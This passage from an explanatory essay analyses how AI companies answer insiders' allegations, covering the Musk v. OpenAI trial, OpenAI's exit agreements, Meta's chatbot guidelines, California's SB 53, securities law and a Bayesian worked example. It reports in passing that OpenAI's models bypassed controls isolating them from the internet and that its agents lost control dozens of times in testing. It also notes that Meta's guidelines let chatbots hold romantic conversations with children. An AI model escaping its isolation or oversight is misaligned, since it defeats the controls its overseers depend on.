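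Amodei and Sutskever now run companies that compete with OpenAI, which is a reason to be cautious about what they say today but a weaker reason to dismiss notes they made while they still worked there. However, whoever gave the documents to the reporters chose which ones to give. OpenAI said in its summary that WilmerHale evaluated issues people had raised with the old board, which presumably included Sutskever's complaints, but it did not say what the issues were or which of them WilmerHale believed.

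### The trial as a check

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. The exhibits and sworn testimony, including Sutskever's October 2025 deposition, let outsiders check several of the parties' public statements.

| Earlier public statement | What the court record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: in 2017 Musk agreed to a for-profit | Notes of the September 2017 call; Musk's own filing accepts that the founders discussed a for-profit arm | Supported |
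| Musk: OpenAI's founders had secret plans | Brockman's journal: "the true answer is that we want him out" | Supported in part |
| OpenAI: the founders' preference for a for-profit was no secret | Brockman expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they hadn't been honest about it | Contradicted, unless he was describing a plan they dropped |
| OpenAI: it needed a for-profit to serve its mission | Brockman's question to himself about making $1 billion | Complicated |
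| Toner and McCauley: senior leaders accused Altman of lying | Sutskever's memo to the independent directors | Supported |
| WilmerHale summary: the old board acted in haste | Sutskever's testimony that the process was rushed | Supported |

Brockman's testimony about money got a lot of attention. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that he valued his stake in OpenAI at almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer also questioned him about a 2017 journal entry that read, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" A founder can want to be rich and also believe that a nonprofit can't pay for enough computers. OpenAI had already published a related admission in December 2024, in the email of 20 September 2017 in which Brockman and Sutskever told Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of financial return drive their decisions. Few people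 noticed it in such a long post.

Sutskever's deposition supports both sides of the 2023 dispute. He confirmed he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, so Toner and McCauley hadn't invented or inflated the complaints that reached them. But he said much of his material came from Murati, and that he hadn't checked some of it with the people involved. His testimony is therefore strong evidence that a senior executive made the accusation, but weaker evidence that each incident happened as he described it.

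The verdict came on 18 May 2026 and didn't settle who had been truthful. OPB reported that a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) noted that the jurors hadn't ruled on the merits of his complaint about OpenAI's change of structure. They also didn't decide his claim that Microsoft had helped, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

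Supporters of either side can read too much into the judge's remarks. In January she wrote that the journal entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive", as The Next Web reported, but she was then deciding only whether the case should go to trial. After the verdict she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026), but that finding was about dates.

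Musk had three years to sue, so the jurors presumably thought that he knew, or should have known, what OpenAI was doing well before 2024. That counts somewhat against his claim that Altman and Brockman turned to making money without his knowledge, but it doesn't show whether they were honest with him in 2017. DW reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal might be difficult because the timing was a question of fact.

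## Policy changes announced after exposure

A post-exposure change is a change of policy or practice that a company announces after an allegation has become public. The term refers only to the order of events and doesn't imply that the allegation was true or that it caused the change.

Suppose the invented company announces, a week after its former employee's post, that every model will now get at least six weeks of safety testing. This is an admission if the company accepts that one week was too short. It could also be a precaution, if managers still think one week was enough but want to reassure customers. The change may already have been under way, in which case someone should have a draft that predates the post. Or it may be a gesture that changes nothing important, as it would be if the executive who approved the last cut to testing could waive the new minimum whenever a launch was late.

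A company may have started a reform before an insider's post, released it sooner because of the post, and admitted fault in the same announcement. Critics tend to conclude from the date that the company got caught, while the company tends to reply that the work had begun months earlier. Neither claim is well supported without a record written before the post.

### Why US courts exclude later repairs

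Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person can't use a later safety measure to prove that the defendant was negligent or that its product was defective. If a shop fits a handrail after a customer falls on the stairs, the customer's lawyer can't tell the jury that the handrail proves the stairs were unsafe. The drafting committee meant the rule to cover changes in company rules as well as physical repairs.

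The committee gave two reasons. The first is that a repair isn't really an admission, since a careful shopkeeper might add a handrail after a customer simply tripped. The committee quoted an English judge, Baron Bramwell, who in 1869 rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The second reason, which the committee thought was stronger, is that some people wouldn't make repairs if the repairs counted against them.

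Only the first reason concerns what a repair shows, and the committee conceded that this reason couldn't justify the ban by itself, because the inference from repair to fault is "still a possible one". So courts exclude the evidence largely to protect the incentive to make repairs. Newspaper readers don't award damages, so they can give a policy change some weight as evidence. The incentive still matters outside court, though, because if the public treated every reform as a confession, companies would have a reason to reform quietly or not at all.

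Readers can learn more from the rule's exceptions. A court may admit evidence of a later repair to show that the defendant controlled what it repaired, or that the repair was feasible, if the defendant disputes that point. In one case the committee cited, a road contractor put out warning signs after an accident, and the court accepted them as evidence that the contractor controlled that part of the road. Similarly, a company that drops a contract clause within days of an article has shown that it could have dropped the clause earlier.

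Courts disagree about whether the rule covers only changes connected to the injury. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) compares two cases. In a lawsuit over surgical mesh, the judge required a causal connection, because otherwise the rule could cover a change made ten years later. In a lawsuit over a cooling device that had damaged a patient's toe, an appeals court excluded a new warning label and called the manufacturer's motive for adding it irrelevant. McQuillan prefers the first approach. It is also better for readers, because they can't learn anything about an allegation from an unrelated change.

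### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

Altman replied on X the next day, in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign the exit documents. He accepted that the documents had contained "a provision about potential equity cancellation" and said it should never have been there. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. He added that staff had already spent about a month fixing the paperwork.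 Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees a similar timeline in a message that leaked to Vox.

Piper's second report, on Wednesday 22 May, included documents that OpenAI executives had signed. Kwon had signed a termination letter that required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested shares. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handles OpenAI's equity, as Business Insider also reported. Those papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' shares or block their sale.

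Piper obtained emails showing how OpenAI used these powers. In two cases, it gave departing employees seven days to sign. When one asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". After another refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI told him he couldn't take part in future share sales unless he signed. Staff of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, so he would have kept his shares but been unable to sell them.

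Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting that Wednesday, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On Thursday 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was also removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and releasing former staff from their promise not to criticise the company, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A spokesperson told Gizmodo, in *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, that the company was "incredibly sorry" that it was only now changing the language.

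| Component | OpenAI's reply | Status | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clause existed | Altman acknowledged it | Conceded | The documents in Vox |
| OpenAI used it as a threat | The memo accepted that leavers "may have been informed" they had to sign to keep their shares | Conceded | Emails to leavers |
| OpenAI took someone's equity | Altman and the memo said it never had | Specifically denied | No publicly known case |
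| Altman knew | He said he hadn't known | Specifically denied | His signature on the 2023 papers |

The denial that OpenAI took equity may well be true, but Piper's first report hadn't alleged that it did. A threat can keep people quiet for years without anyone carrying it out. Carrying this one out might have weakened it, since a former employee who had lost millions would have had a strong reason to sue, and a lawsuit could have made the clause public.

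The publicity very probably determined when OpenAI made the change, even if work on it had already begun. By Kwon's account, his team had already noticed the problem when Lightcap signed an exit document containing the restrictive terms on 29 April 2024. Lawyers may have been redrafting the contract by then, but OpenAI could have stopped sending the old one immediately. It began releasing former staff from the terms less than a week after the first article, so the difficulty of releasing them doesn't explain the delay in April.

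### Who knew about the clause

OpenAI's apology and memo amount to an admission that the clause was wrong. They don't help establish what Altman knew, because he would have had the same reasons to remove the clause whether he had just discovered it or had known for a year.

Altman's signature shows that he approved the incorporation papers, but not that he read them, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have prepared. The "this" in his denial is also vague, because he could have known that OpenAI had the power to cancel shares without knowing that staff were using it to make people sign. But the power was unusual, which counts against him. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", and the papers Altman signed contained the same 60-day condition as the exit letters. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could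 have got there without his knowledge, the company didn't answer directly.

The evidence about Kwon is stronger, because his signature was on a letter that stated the condition plainly. He told staff it was "on me" that the problem had lasted so long. He was accepting responsibility for not catching the clause, which is a milder fault than having known about it.

In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the agreements and his involvement in them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). He made the accusation in a court declaration supporting a brief by twelve former employees in Musk's lawsuit. Markov worked at Anthropic by then, which may have biased him. But he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he could lose a lot of money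 if Musk won. OpenAI's statement to Fortune was about its nonprofit and didn't address the accusation.

A court declaration is stronger evidence than a post on X, but its value still depends on what Markov saw. It would be strong evidence if he heard Altman discuss the clause before May 2024, but if he compared the apology with the documents in Vox, he was drawing the same inference as any other reader. The judge refused to accept the former employees' brief because its factual assertions didn't help with the legal questions she was deciding, so she didn't rule on whether the charge was true.

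Altman testified in the same case in May 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes his description of himself to the jury. Although he gave it under oath, the description is a general reassurance and doesn't establish whether he had read the papers he signed in 2023.

### Meta's chatbot guidelines

Meta's reply to a leaked document in August 2025 was quicker and narrower. Reuters had obtained more than 200 pages of internal guidelines on what Meta's chatbots could say. The guidelines allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the guidelines.

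Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the passages "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them. He said such conversations with children should never have been allowed, and acknowledged that the company's enforcement had been inconsistent.

Stone admits the passages existed but calls them "erroneous", which suggests a slip. Yet they were instructions for the people who built and trained the chatbots, and several departments had approved them. Stone may have meant that the passages conflicted with a broader Meta rule against sexualising children. Meta would then have had two contradictory rules, and its staff could have followed the wrong one in good faith. Calling the passages an error doesn't explain how they got through so many reviewers.

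Meta removed the passages after Reuters sent its questions and before the article appeared. The questions most likely prompted the change, because the passages had already passed internal approval. A reader who knew only that the change came before the article might think Meta had found the problem by itself. Meta had not yet revised some other passages that Reuters raised, including one that allowed a chatbot to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. So Meta had corrected particular paragraphs, and the article gave little reason to think it had reviewed the whole document first.

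### Three later changes at OpenAI

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns is older than the date on its web page, 12 January 2026, which could make it look like a response to criticism that winter. OpenAI (2026) describes the text as recently revised and traces the company's anonymous reporting line to April 2024, a month before the first Vox article. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, noted that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so only after the press exposed the exit agreements.

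OpenAI's January revision of the policy was more likely a response to California's SB 53, which took effect at the start of that month, than to the exit agreements. The law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the revised policy, OpenAI names the law and tells staff that they can report violations to the state's Attorney General. The exit agreements may still have prompted OpenAI to publish a policy in the first place.

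OpenAI's policy bans retaliation and lets staff go to government agencies without telling the company first. It is weaker on safety concerns. When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI commits to giving an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. When someone raises a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, which is "not considered a formal investigation". This check may suit an honest technical disagreement, but it offers little to someone who thinks well-informed senior people made a reckless decision.

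The policy also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct. OpenAI has trade secrets to protect, and few companies would encourage staff to send documents to reporters. Still, the policy would not have protected whoever leaked the exit documents, except perhaps in the European Union, where the law sometimes protects public disclosures. Its section on outside reporting covers public authorities but doesn't mention private evaluators such as METR, so it wouldn't have settled whether Korbak could tell METR what he did.

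The Safety Fellowship has less to do with any allegation. OpenAI launched it on 6 April 2026 and invited outside researchers to do independent safety work at the company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The New Yorker published its investigation of Altman that month, and critics could easily read the fellowship as a distraction. Even a same-day launch would be poor evidence that the article led OpenAI to create the fellowship, because a fellowship takes time to plan. But OpenAI had probably seen the magazine's questions before the launch and could have chosen the date with the article in mind. Internal planning emails would show whether it did. The fellowship might be a good research programme, but paying outsiders to study AI safety doesn't answer a charge that the chief executive misled his colleagues.

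OpenAI's plan to admit outside assessors addresses insiders' complaints more directly. The company made the pledge in September 2026 and announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. The pledge followed the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, among other events, and it's impossible to tell from the dates alone which of these influenced the decision. OpenAI had already given METR access to investigate the attack that summer, so part of the change was under way before the pledge.

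### Was the problem fixed?

A company's remedy can be good or useless whether or not the allegation is true, so it is worth judging the two separately. A real remedy covers past cases, because a new contract doesn't help someone who signed the old one. It is written down, so that people can hold the company to it, and outsiders can check that it happened. It is also still in force a year later, when reporters have moved on.

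| Change | Covers past cases | Written down | Outsiders can check | In force a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Mostly | Yes, in varying words | Yes, through former staff | Apparently |
| Meta's guidelines | No | Yes, but unpublished | Only by testing the chatbots | Unclear |
| OpenAI's raising-concerns policy | No | Yes, published | The text, but not how OpenAI applies it | Yes, in revised form |
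| OpenAI's Safety Fellowship | No | Announced | Through the fellows' published work | Too early |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Unclear | Yes, in agreements | Partly | Too early |

Of these changes, the one to exit agreements holds up best, though outsiders had trouble confirming it at first. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from around the end of May 2024, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed and found only five who had publicly reported their release. A comment on the post from one former employee suggests why the count was so low. His email had released him from the promise not to criticise OpenAI but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret, so he had to ask for permission before he could tell anyone he was free.

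The emails also differed. In some, OpenAI said it did not "intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than releasing someone from it, because intentions can change. Another former employee pointed out that, under the original terms, both parties had to sign any change, so nobody could be sure what legal effect an email had.

OpenAI's exception for mutual clauses is easier to defend. In those agreements OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee, and it may have been reluctant to release the employee while it stayed bound itself. But the employees who negotiated such terms were probably senior, and senior employees tend to know the most.

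The memo didn't address the threat to keep people out of share sales. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but that wording left open whether sales could depend on what they had signed or said. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI would treat current and former staff alike in future sales, which resolved much of that question.

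Markov's declaration is good evidence for OpenAI on this point. Almost a year after the memo, he accused Altman of lying in a public court filing while he still held a large amount of OpenAI stock. Eleven other former employees joined the same brief. They would have been much less likely to do that if they thought the company could easily take their shares. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their open letter about a week after news of their dismissal, which also suggests that OpenAI hadn't gone back to the old terms.

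Meta's changes are harder to check because the company declined to show Reuters the revised guidelines. Reporters can test how the chatbots behave on a given day, but they can't tell from that which rules the trainers were following. Meta later went further than deleting passages. At the end of August 2025 it said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. The suspension was a much stronger safeguard while it lasted, so whether teenagers are still protected depends on what the new version allows. None of these steps helped children who had already had romantic conversations with the chatbots.

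Outsiders can read OpenAI's raising-concerns policy but can't see how many people use it or what happens to them. Each year, OpenAI could publish how many safety reports it received and how many led to a change, without identifying anyone.

The assessors may eventually provide some evidence of that kind about safety work. According to OpenAI's November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Those limits may be necessary for people who work with unreleased models. They would matter most after another incident like the Hugging Face attack, when a delay of a few months could hold back a finding until the public debate had ended.

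## Why a truthful company may answer vaguely

A company that has done nothing wrong may still refuse to say why it dismissed someone or how long a test took. A guarded answer is a vague or partial reply that law, privacy, security or an open investigation could explain. Guilty companies can give the same reasons, so it helps to ask how much of the vagueness each reason explains.

### Innocent reasons for a guarded answer

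Privacy matters most when an insider has left on bad terms. A company that tells reporters a former employee copied files is disclosing part of his personnel record, and he may sue for defamation. Truth is a defence in the US, but even a company that wins the case may spend years on it and have to hand over internal documents. The company can still publish the rule it believes he broke. OpenAI didn't do this after the dismissals of October 2026.

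Once someone has sued a company, they can quote its public statements in court, so its lawyers will want it to say very little. The company may also need to protect trade secrets and security. A testing schedule can reveal a launch date to competitors, and a detailed account of how an AI agent escaped its test environment could help someone repeat the escape. But companies can often answer without revealing secrets. In 2024 OpenAI could have said whether Leike's team was getting its promised 20 per cent of computing power without revealing how much computing power that was.

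A company that has only begun to investigate may not know the answer. OpenAI promised a technical report on July's Hugging Face attack, and on 26 August it published a report acknowledging that its models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A press officer who has three hours to reply before a story is published may not be able to reach the engineer who ran the tests.

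Companies also worry that answering one charge will oblige them to answer all of them. If a company denies four allegations out of five, many readers will assume that the fifth is true, so it may refuse to discuss any. The California Attorney General's office likewise told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation of OpenAI. If the office always gives that answer, the answer isn't evidence either way. But a company that normally rebuts false rumours can't expect readers to disregard its silence about a particular rumour.

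| Reason | What the company can usually still disclose | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy or defamation | The rule, the date its investigation began, and whether anyone outside reviewed the decision | The employee agrees to disclosure |
| A lawsuit | Its formal answer to the complaint | The case ends |
| Trade secrets or security | The date and type of incident, and why it is withholding the rest | It fixes the flaw or releases the model |
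| An unfinished inquiry | Who is running it, what it covers and when it should finish | The inquiry finishes |
| A short deadline | When it expects to answer | A few days pass |
| Fear of having to answer everything | Its usual policy on commenting | It answers similar charges |

A company that answers vaguely in public may have a detailed answer it hasn't published. In Fortune (2025), partners at the law firm Paul Hastings advised companies facing a hostile report from a short seller, an investor who profits if the share price falls, to review the report line by line and work out the right response "(if any)". They recommended doing the review under legal privilege, which helps keep the notes from opponents in court. A company that treats an insider's claim the same way may soon know exactly which parts are false and still say nothing about them in public.

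### "No comment" and false denials

US securities law makes a false answer much riskier than no answer. Rule 10b-5 bans untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling any security. It also bans omitting a material fact if that makes the company's other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

The Supreme Court applied the rule to corporate denials in Basic v. Levinson (1988). In September 1976, Basic's directors and officers began meeting with another company, Combustion Engineering, about a possible merger. During 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger. In December 1978, its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued, alleging that the denials had kept the share price down.

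Basic argued that merger talks weren't material until the two sides had agreed on price and structure, partly because companies need secrecy to negotiate. The Court disagreed, reasoning that a need for secrecy might justify saying nothing but didn't affect whether investors would care about the talks. Their interest depended on how likely the merger was and how much it would matter to the company.

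The Court wrote in a footnote that "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading under Rule 10b-5," and that "no comment" is generally equivalent to silence (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). Basic could therefore have refused to discuss the talks, but if they were material, it could not lawfully mislead investors by denying them.

The day after the decision, the law firm Wachtell Lipton sent clients a memo, *No Comment* (1988), stressing the importance of giving that response to questions about mergers. The firm overstated the ruling when it also told clients that the Court had found denials of merger talks misleading. The Court had sent the case back for reconsideration under its new test of what was material.

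The Court noted that if a company denies every false rumour and says "no comment" only about true ones, investors will learn that "no comment" means "yes". The company can keep a secret this way only if it also says "no comment" when it has nothing to hide. Investors then get fewer honest denials, as Basic's lawyer had warned at the oral argument, according to the transcript published by the U.S. Supreme Court.

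Langevoort (2025) calls the footnote on silence "pure dicta", meaning the Court didn't need it to decide the case. But in Macquarie v. Moab Partners (2024), the Court held that silence alone doesn't break the rule's ban on misleading statements, though a half-truth can. A company that tells a half-truth about something important to investors may therefore be in more legal danger than one that says nothing.

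OpenAI and Anthropic both moved towards a stock market listing in 2026, but the rule already covered them because it applies to any security, including private shares that a company sells to investors or lets its staff sell. A listing makes a false denial more dangerous for the company because the Court in Basic also let investors in widely traded shares presume that the market price reflected the company's public statements. Those investors didn't each have to prove that they had relied on a denial. A buyer of private shares usually has to prove it.

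To prove securities fraud, the investor must also show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the fact was material. A lie about safety testing could be material if a failed test would delay a product worth billions, but a lie about why one junior researcher left probably wouldn't be.

### Allegations a company leaves unanswered

In May 2022 the short seller Scorpion Capital published a 183-page slide deck accusing the quantum computing company IonQ of fraud. Scorpion cited unnamed former employees and alleged that the powerful computer IonQ had announced in 2020 was a hoax. IonQ replied the next day with a general denial and a counter-accusation. It said that the report contained "important inaccuracies and mischaracterizations" and that its publisher would profit if the share price fell. The shares fell from $7.86 to $4.34 within two weeks.

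Shareholders who sued IonQ argued that the company had conceded the report's accuracy by not disputing its specific allegations. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *Defeo v. IonQ, Inc.* (2025). Judge Agee noted that the shareholders had quoted only a line in which IonQ's chairman praised his team, leaving out the passage about inaccuracies. He added in a footnote that they had cited no authority requiring "a point-by-point rebuttal" instead of a blanket denial. He wrote that such a requirement would be an impossible standard for companies that "likely have more important things to do".

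In *When Short Sellers Strike*, Perla and Lewis (2025) discuss the ruling for an audience of public companies. Both work at WilmerHale, the firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal, and Perla has defended more than a hundred securities class actions. They advise companies to prepare reply templates and to avoid defensive statements that opponents could use in court. If AI companies follow this sensible legal advice, some of their replies will sound evasive whether or not the accusation is true.

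The IonQ ruling decided only whether the report or the reply had revealed a fraud to the market and so caused the shareholders' losses. It did not decide whether IonQ had committed fraud. A named insider with documents is also a much more credible source than Scorpion, which had disclaimed the accuracy of its sources and reserved the right to paraphrase their quotations. In an earlier case that Perla and Lewis describe, another appeals court accepted that a short seller's report could have exposed the truth, because the short seller had checked a children's entertainment company's claims against published broadcast schedules.

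Agee allowed that a company's tacit admission could, in theory, confirm someone else's allegation. But a general denial that skips the details isn't such an admission, and readers of insider disputes have good reason not to treat it as one. They can record the skipped details as generally denied or unanswered, but not as conceded.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 regulates what AI companies say about safety, whether or not anyone is buying shares. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), forbids frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" that their models pose, or about how they manage that risk. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework", the safety policy it must publish and follow.

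A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A company's false claim that it ran every test its framework requires would fall under the ban, but a false statement about exit agreements usually wouldn't.

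The ban exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so the exemption may not protect a spokesperson who sincerely believes a claim but never checked it. The exemption could matter in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, in which OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance". Even if OpenAI had misread its own framework, it could argue that its reading was honest and reasonable.

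The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California Assembly analysis. The fine is small for a company whose president values his own stake at almost $30 billion. The company would probably worry more about a lawsuit that forced it to hand over test logs.

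Under SB 53, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the full text for five years and, as far as the need for secrecy allows, describe the kind of information it removed and explain why. A company could answer an insider the same way, by identifying what it is withholding and why.

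SB 53's whistleblower section protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The company can't punish them for reporting this to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with power to investigate, and it can't use a contract to stop them. A worker who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

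That list doesn't include reporters, the general public, or private evaluators such as METR. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that removed protection from contractors, among others. Other California whistleblower law still applies to employees outside the covered group. The protections also give companies another reason to be cautious after a dismissal, because courts can treat a changing explanation as a sign that the first one was a pretext.

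By early December 2026, California had announced no penalty under SB 53. The Midas Project had by then made a second allegation against OpenAI, that it hadn't published promised assessments of dangers such as loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The state announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

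But SB 53 didn't cover the attack itself, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's incident rules count a simple loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. California's November lawsuit instead seeks up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's older unfair competition law, which also covers misleading statements. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so companies may soon have to consider several states' rules before they reply.

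### How legal risk changes the evidence

Suppose the invented company is about to list its shares, and a reporter asks whether it cut safety testing to one week. If it did, its lawyers will forbid a false denial and may suggest, "We don't discuss internal processes." If testing took six weeks, they may suggest the same answer because nobody has checked the logs or the schedule is confidential. The vague answer is therefore weak evidence for the allegation. "Testing took six weeks" is much stronger evidence against it, because a company that knew this was false would be taking a serious legal risk.

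The legal risk of a false denial depends on its subject and on whether the proof could come out. A false statement about testing could interest investors and the Attorney General, and a court could order the company to produce the logs. A false account of an unrecorded conversation about someone's promotion would be much safer to give, so legal risk is less of a reason to trust that kind of denial. Legal risk also doesn't deter everyone, since Rule 10b-5 was more than 30 years old when Basic issued its three denials.

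Investigators can also get answers that reporters can't. According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI misled anyone, because it may have found more incidents later or counted them differently, but a reader who took 27 as the total would have greatly underestimated it.

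The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI may have had proper objections to how much the state requested. But trade secrets and privacy are weaker reasons for withholding records from an investigator, who can agree to keep them confidential, than from a newspaper.

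## What a reply shows about whether the allegation is true

Honest and dishonest companies both tell reporters, "We don't discuss internal processes," so the answer is evidence only if one kind of company gives it more often than the other. The likelihood ratio measures that difference by dividing the probability of a reply if the allegation is true by its probability if the allegation is false. A reply with a ratio above 1 makes the allegation more likely, one with a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and one with a ratio of exactly 1 isn't evidence either way.

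A reader also needs a starting estimate, expressed as odds. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio. If a reply has a ratio of 2, odds of 1 to 1 become 2 to 1, a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or about 67%.

### A worked example

This example uses one component of the invented allegation, that the company cut its testing from six weeks to one. The percentages are also invented. The reader starts at even odds that the claim is true and expects a specific denial, a vague reply or silence. The example leaves out admissions because they nearly settle a component by themselves, since companies rarely confess to things they haven't done.

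| Reply | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific denial | 10% | 60% | 1/6 | 14% |
| Vague reply | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% |
| Silence | 30% | 10% | 3 | 75% |

Counting cases gives the same answers. If 100 of 200 companies facing this charge were guilty, 60 guilty companies and 30 innocent ones would reply vaguely, so two thirds of the vague replies would come from guilty companies. Silence raises the estimate further than a vague reply does, even though a guilty company is twice as likely to be vague as to be silent. This is because the estimate depends on how likely guilty companies are to respond in a given way compared with innocent ones.

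Now suppose lawyers persuade many innocent companies to avoid details, so that they issue a specific denial only 30% of the time, reply vaguely 55% of the time and stay silent 15% of the time. Guilty companies behave as before. The ratio for a vague reply falls to 60 ÷ 55, or about 1.09, which raises the reader's estimate from 50% to only about 52%. Silence now raises it to 67% instead of 75%.

In this version, a specific denial is also less reassuring. It leaves the estimate at 25% instead of 14%, because innocent companies issue fewer denials. But the same lawyers would probably stop some guilty companies from lying. If guilty companies issued a specific denial only 2% of the time, a denial would lower the estimate to about 6%. A denial would be much weaker evidence if nobody could ever prove it false, as with a claim about an unrecorded private conversation. If guilty companies denied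 such a claim 50% of the time and innocent ones 60%, a denial would lower the estimate only to about 45%.

The starting estimate matters as much as the ratio. A reader who gave the allegation a 10% chance and then saw a vague reply with a ratio of 2 should move to 18%. A reader who began at 90%, perhaps after seeing a leaked test schedule, should still be at 60% after a specific denial with a ratio of 1/6. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same denial and still disagree.

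Nobody has measured these percentages for AI companies, so readers have to guess them, and it helps to try more than one guess. For example, OpenAI promised Leike's team a fifth of its computing power, and Altman and Brockman's note after he resigned didn't mention the promise. If OpenAI had kept it, there was perhaps an even chance that they would have said so, and if OpenAI had broken it, they would almost certainly have left it out. The omission then has a ratio of about 2, which raises the probability that OpenAI broke the promise from 50% to 67%. If they had only a one in five chance of mentioning a kept promise, the ratio is 1.25 and the probability rises to 56%. Either way, the omission is weaker evidence than a record of the team's requests for computing power would be.

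Readers can also easily count the same evidence several times. If five reporters ask about the testing and the press office ignores all of them, a single decision probably produced all five silences, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one. Treating them as independent would mean multiplying five ratios of 3 to get 243, which would take the reader from 50% to more than 99%.

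### Companies accused by short sellers

To estimate real ratios, a researcher would need a large collection of accusations, the replies to them and later evidence of who was right. The closest available data come from the stock market, where activist short sellers publish reports criticising companies whose shares they have bet against.

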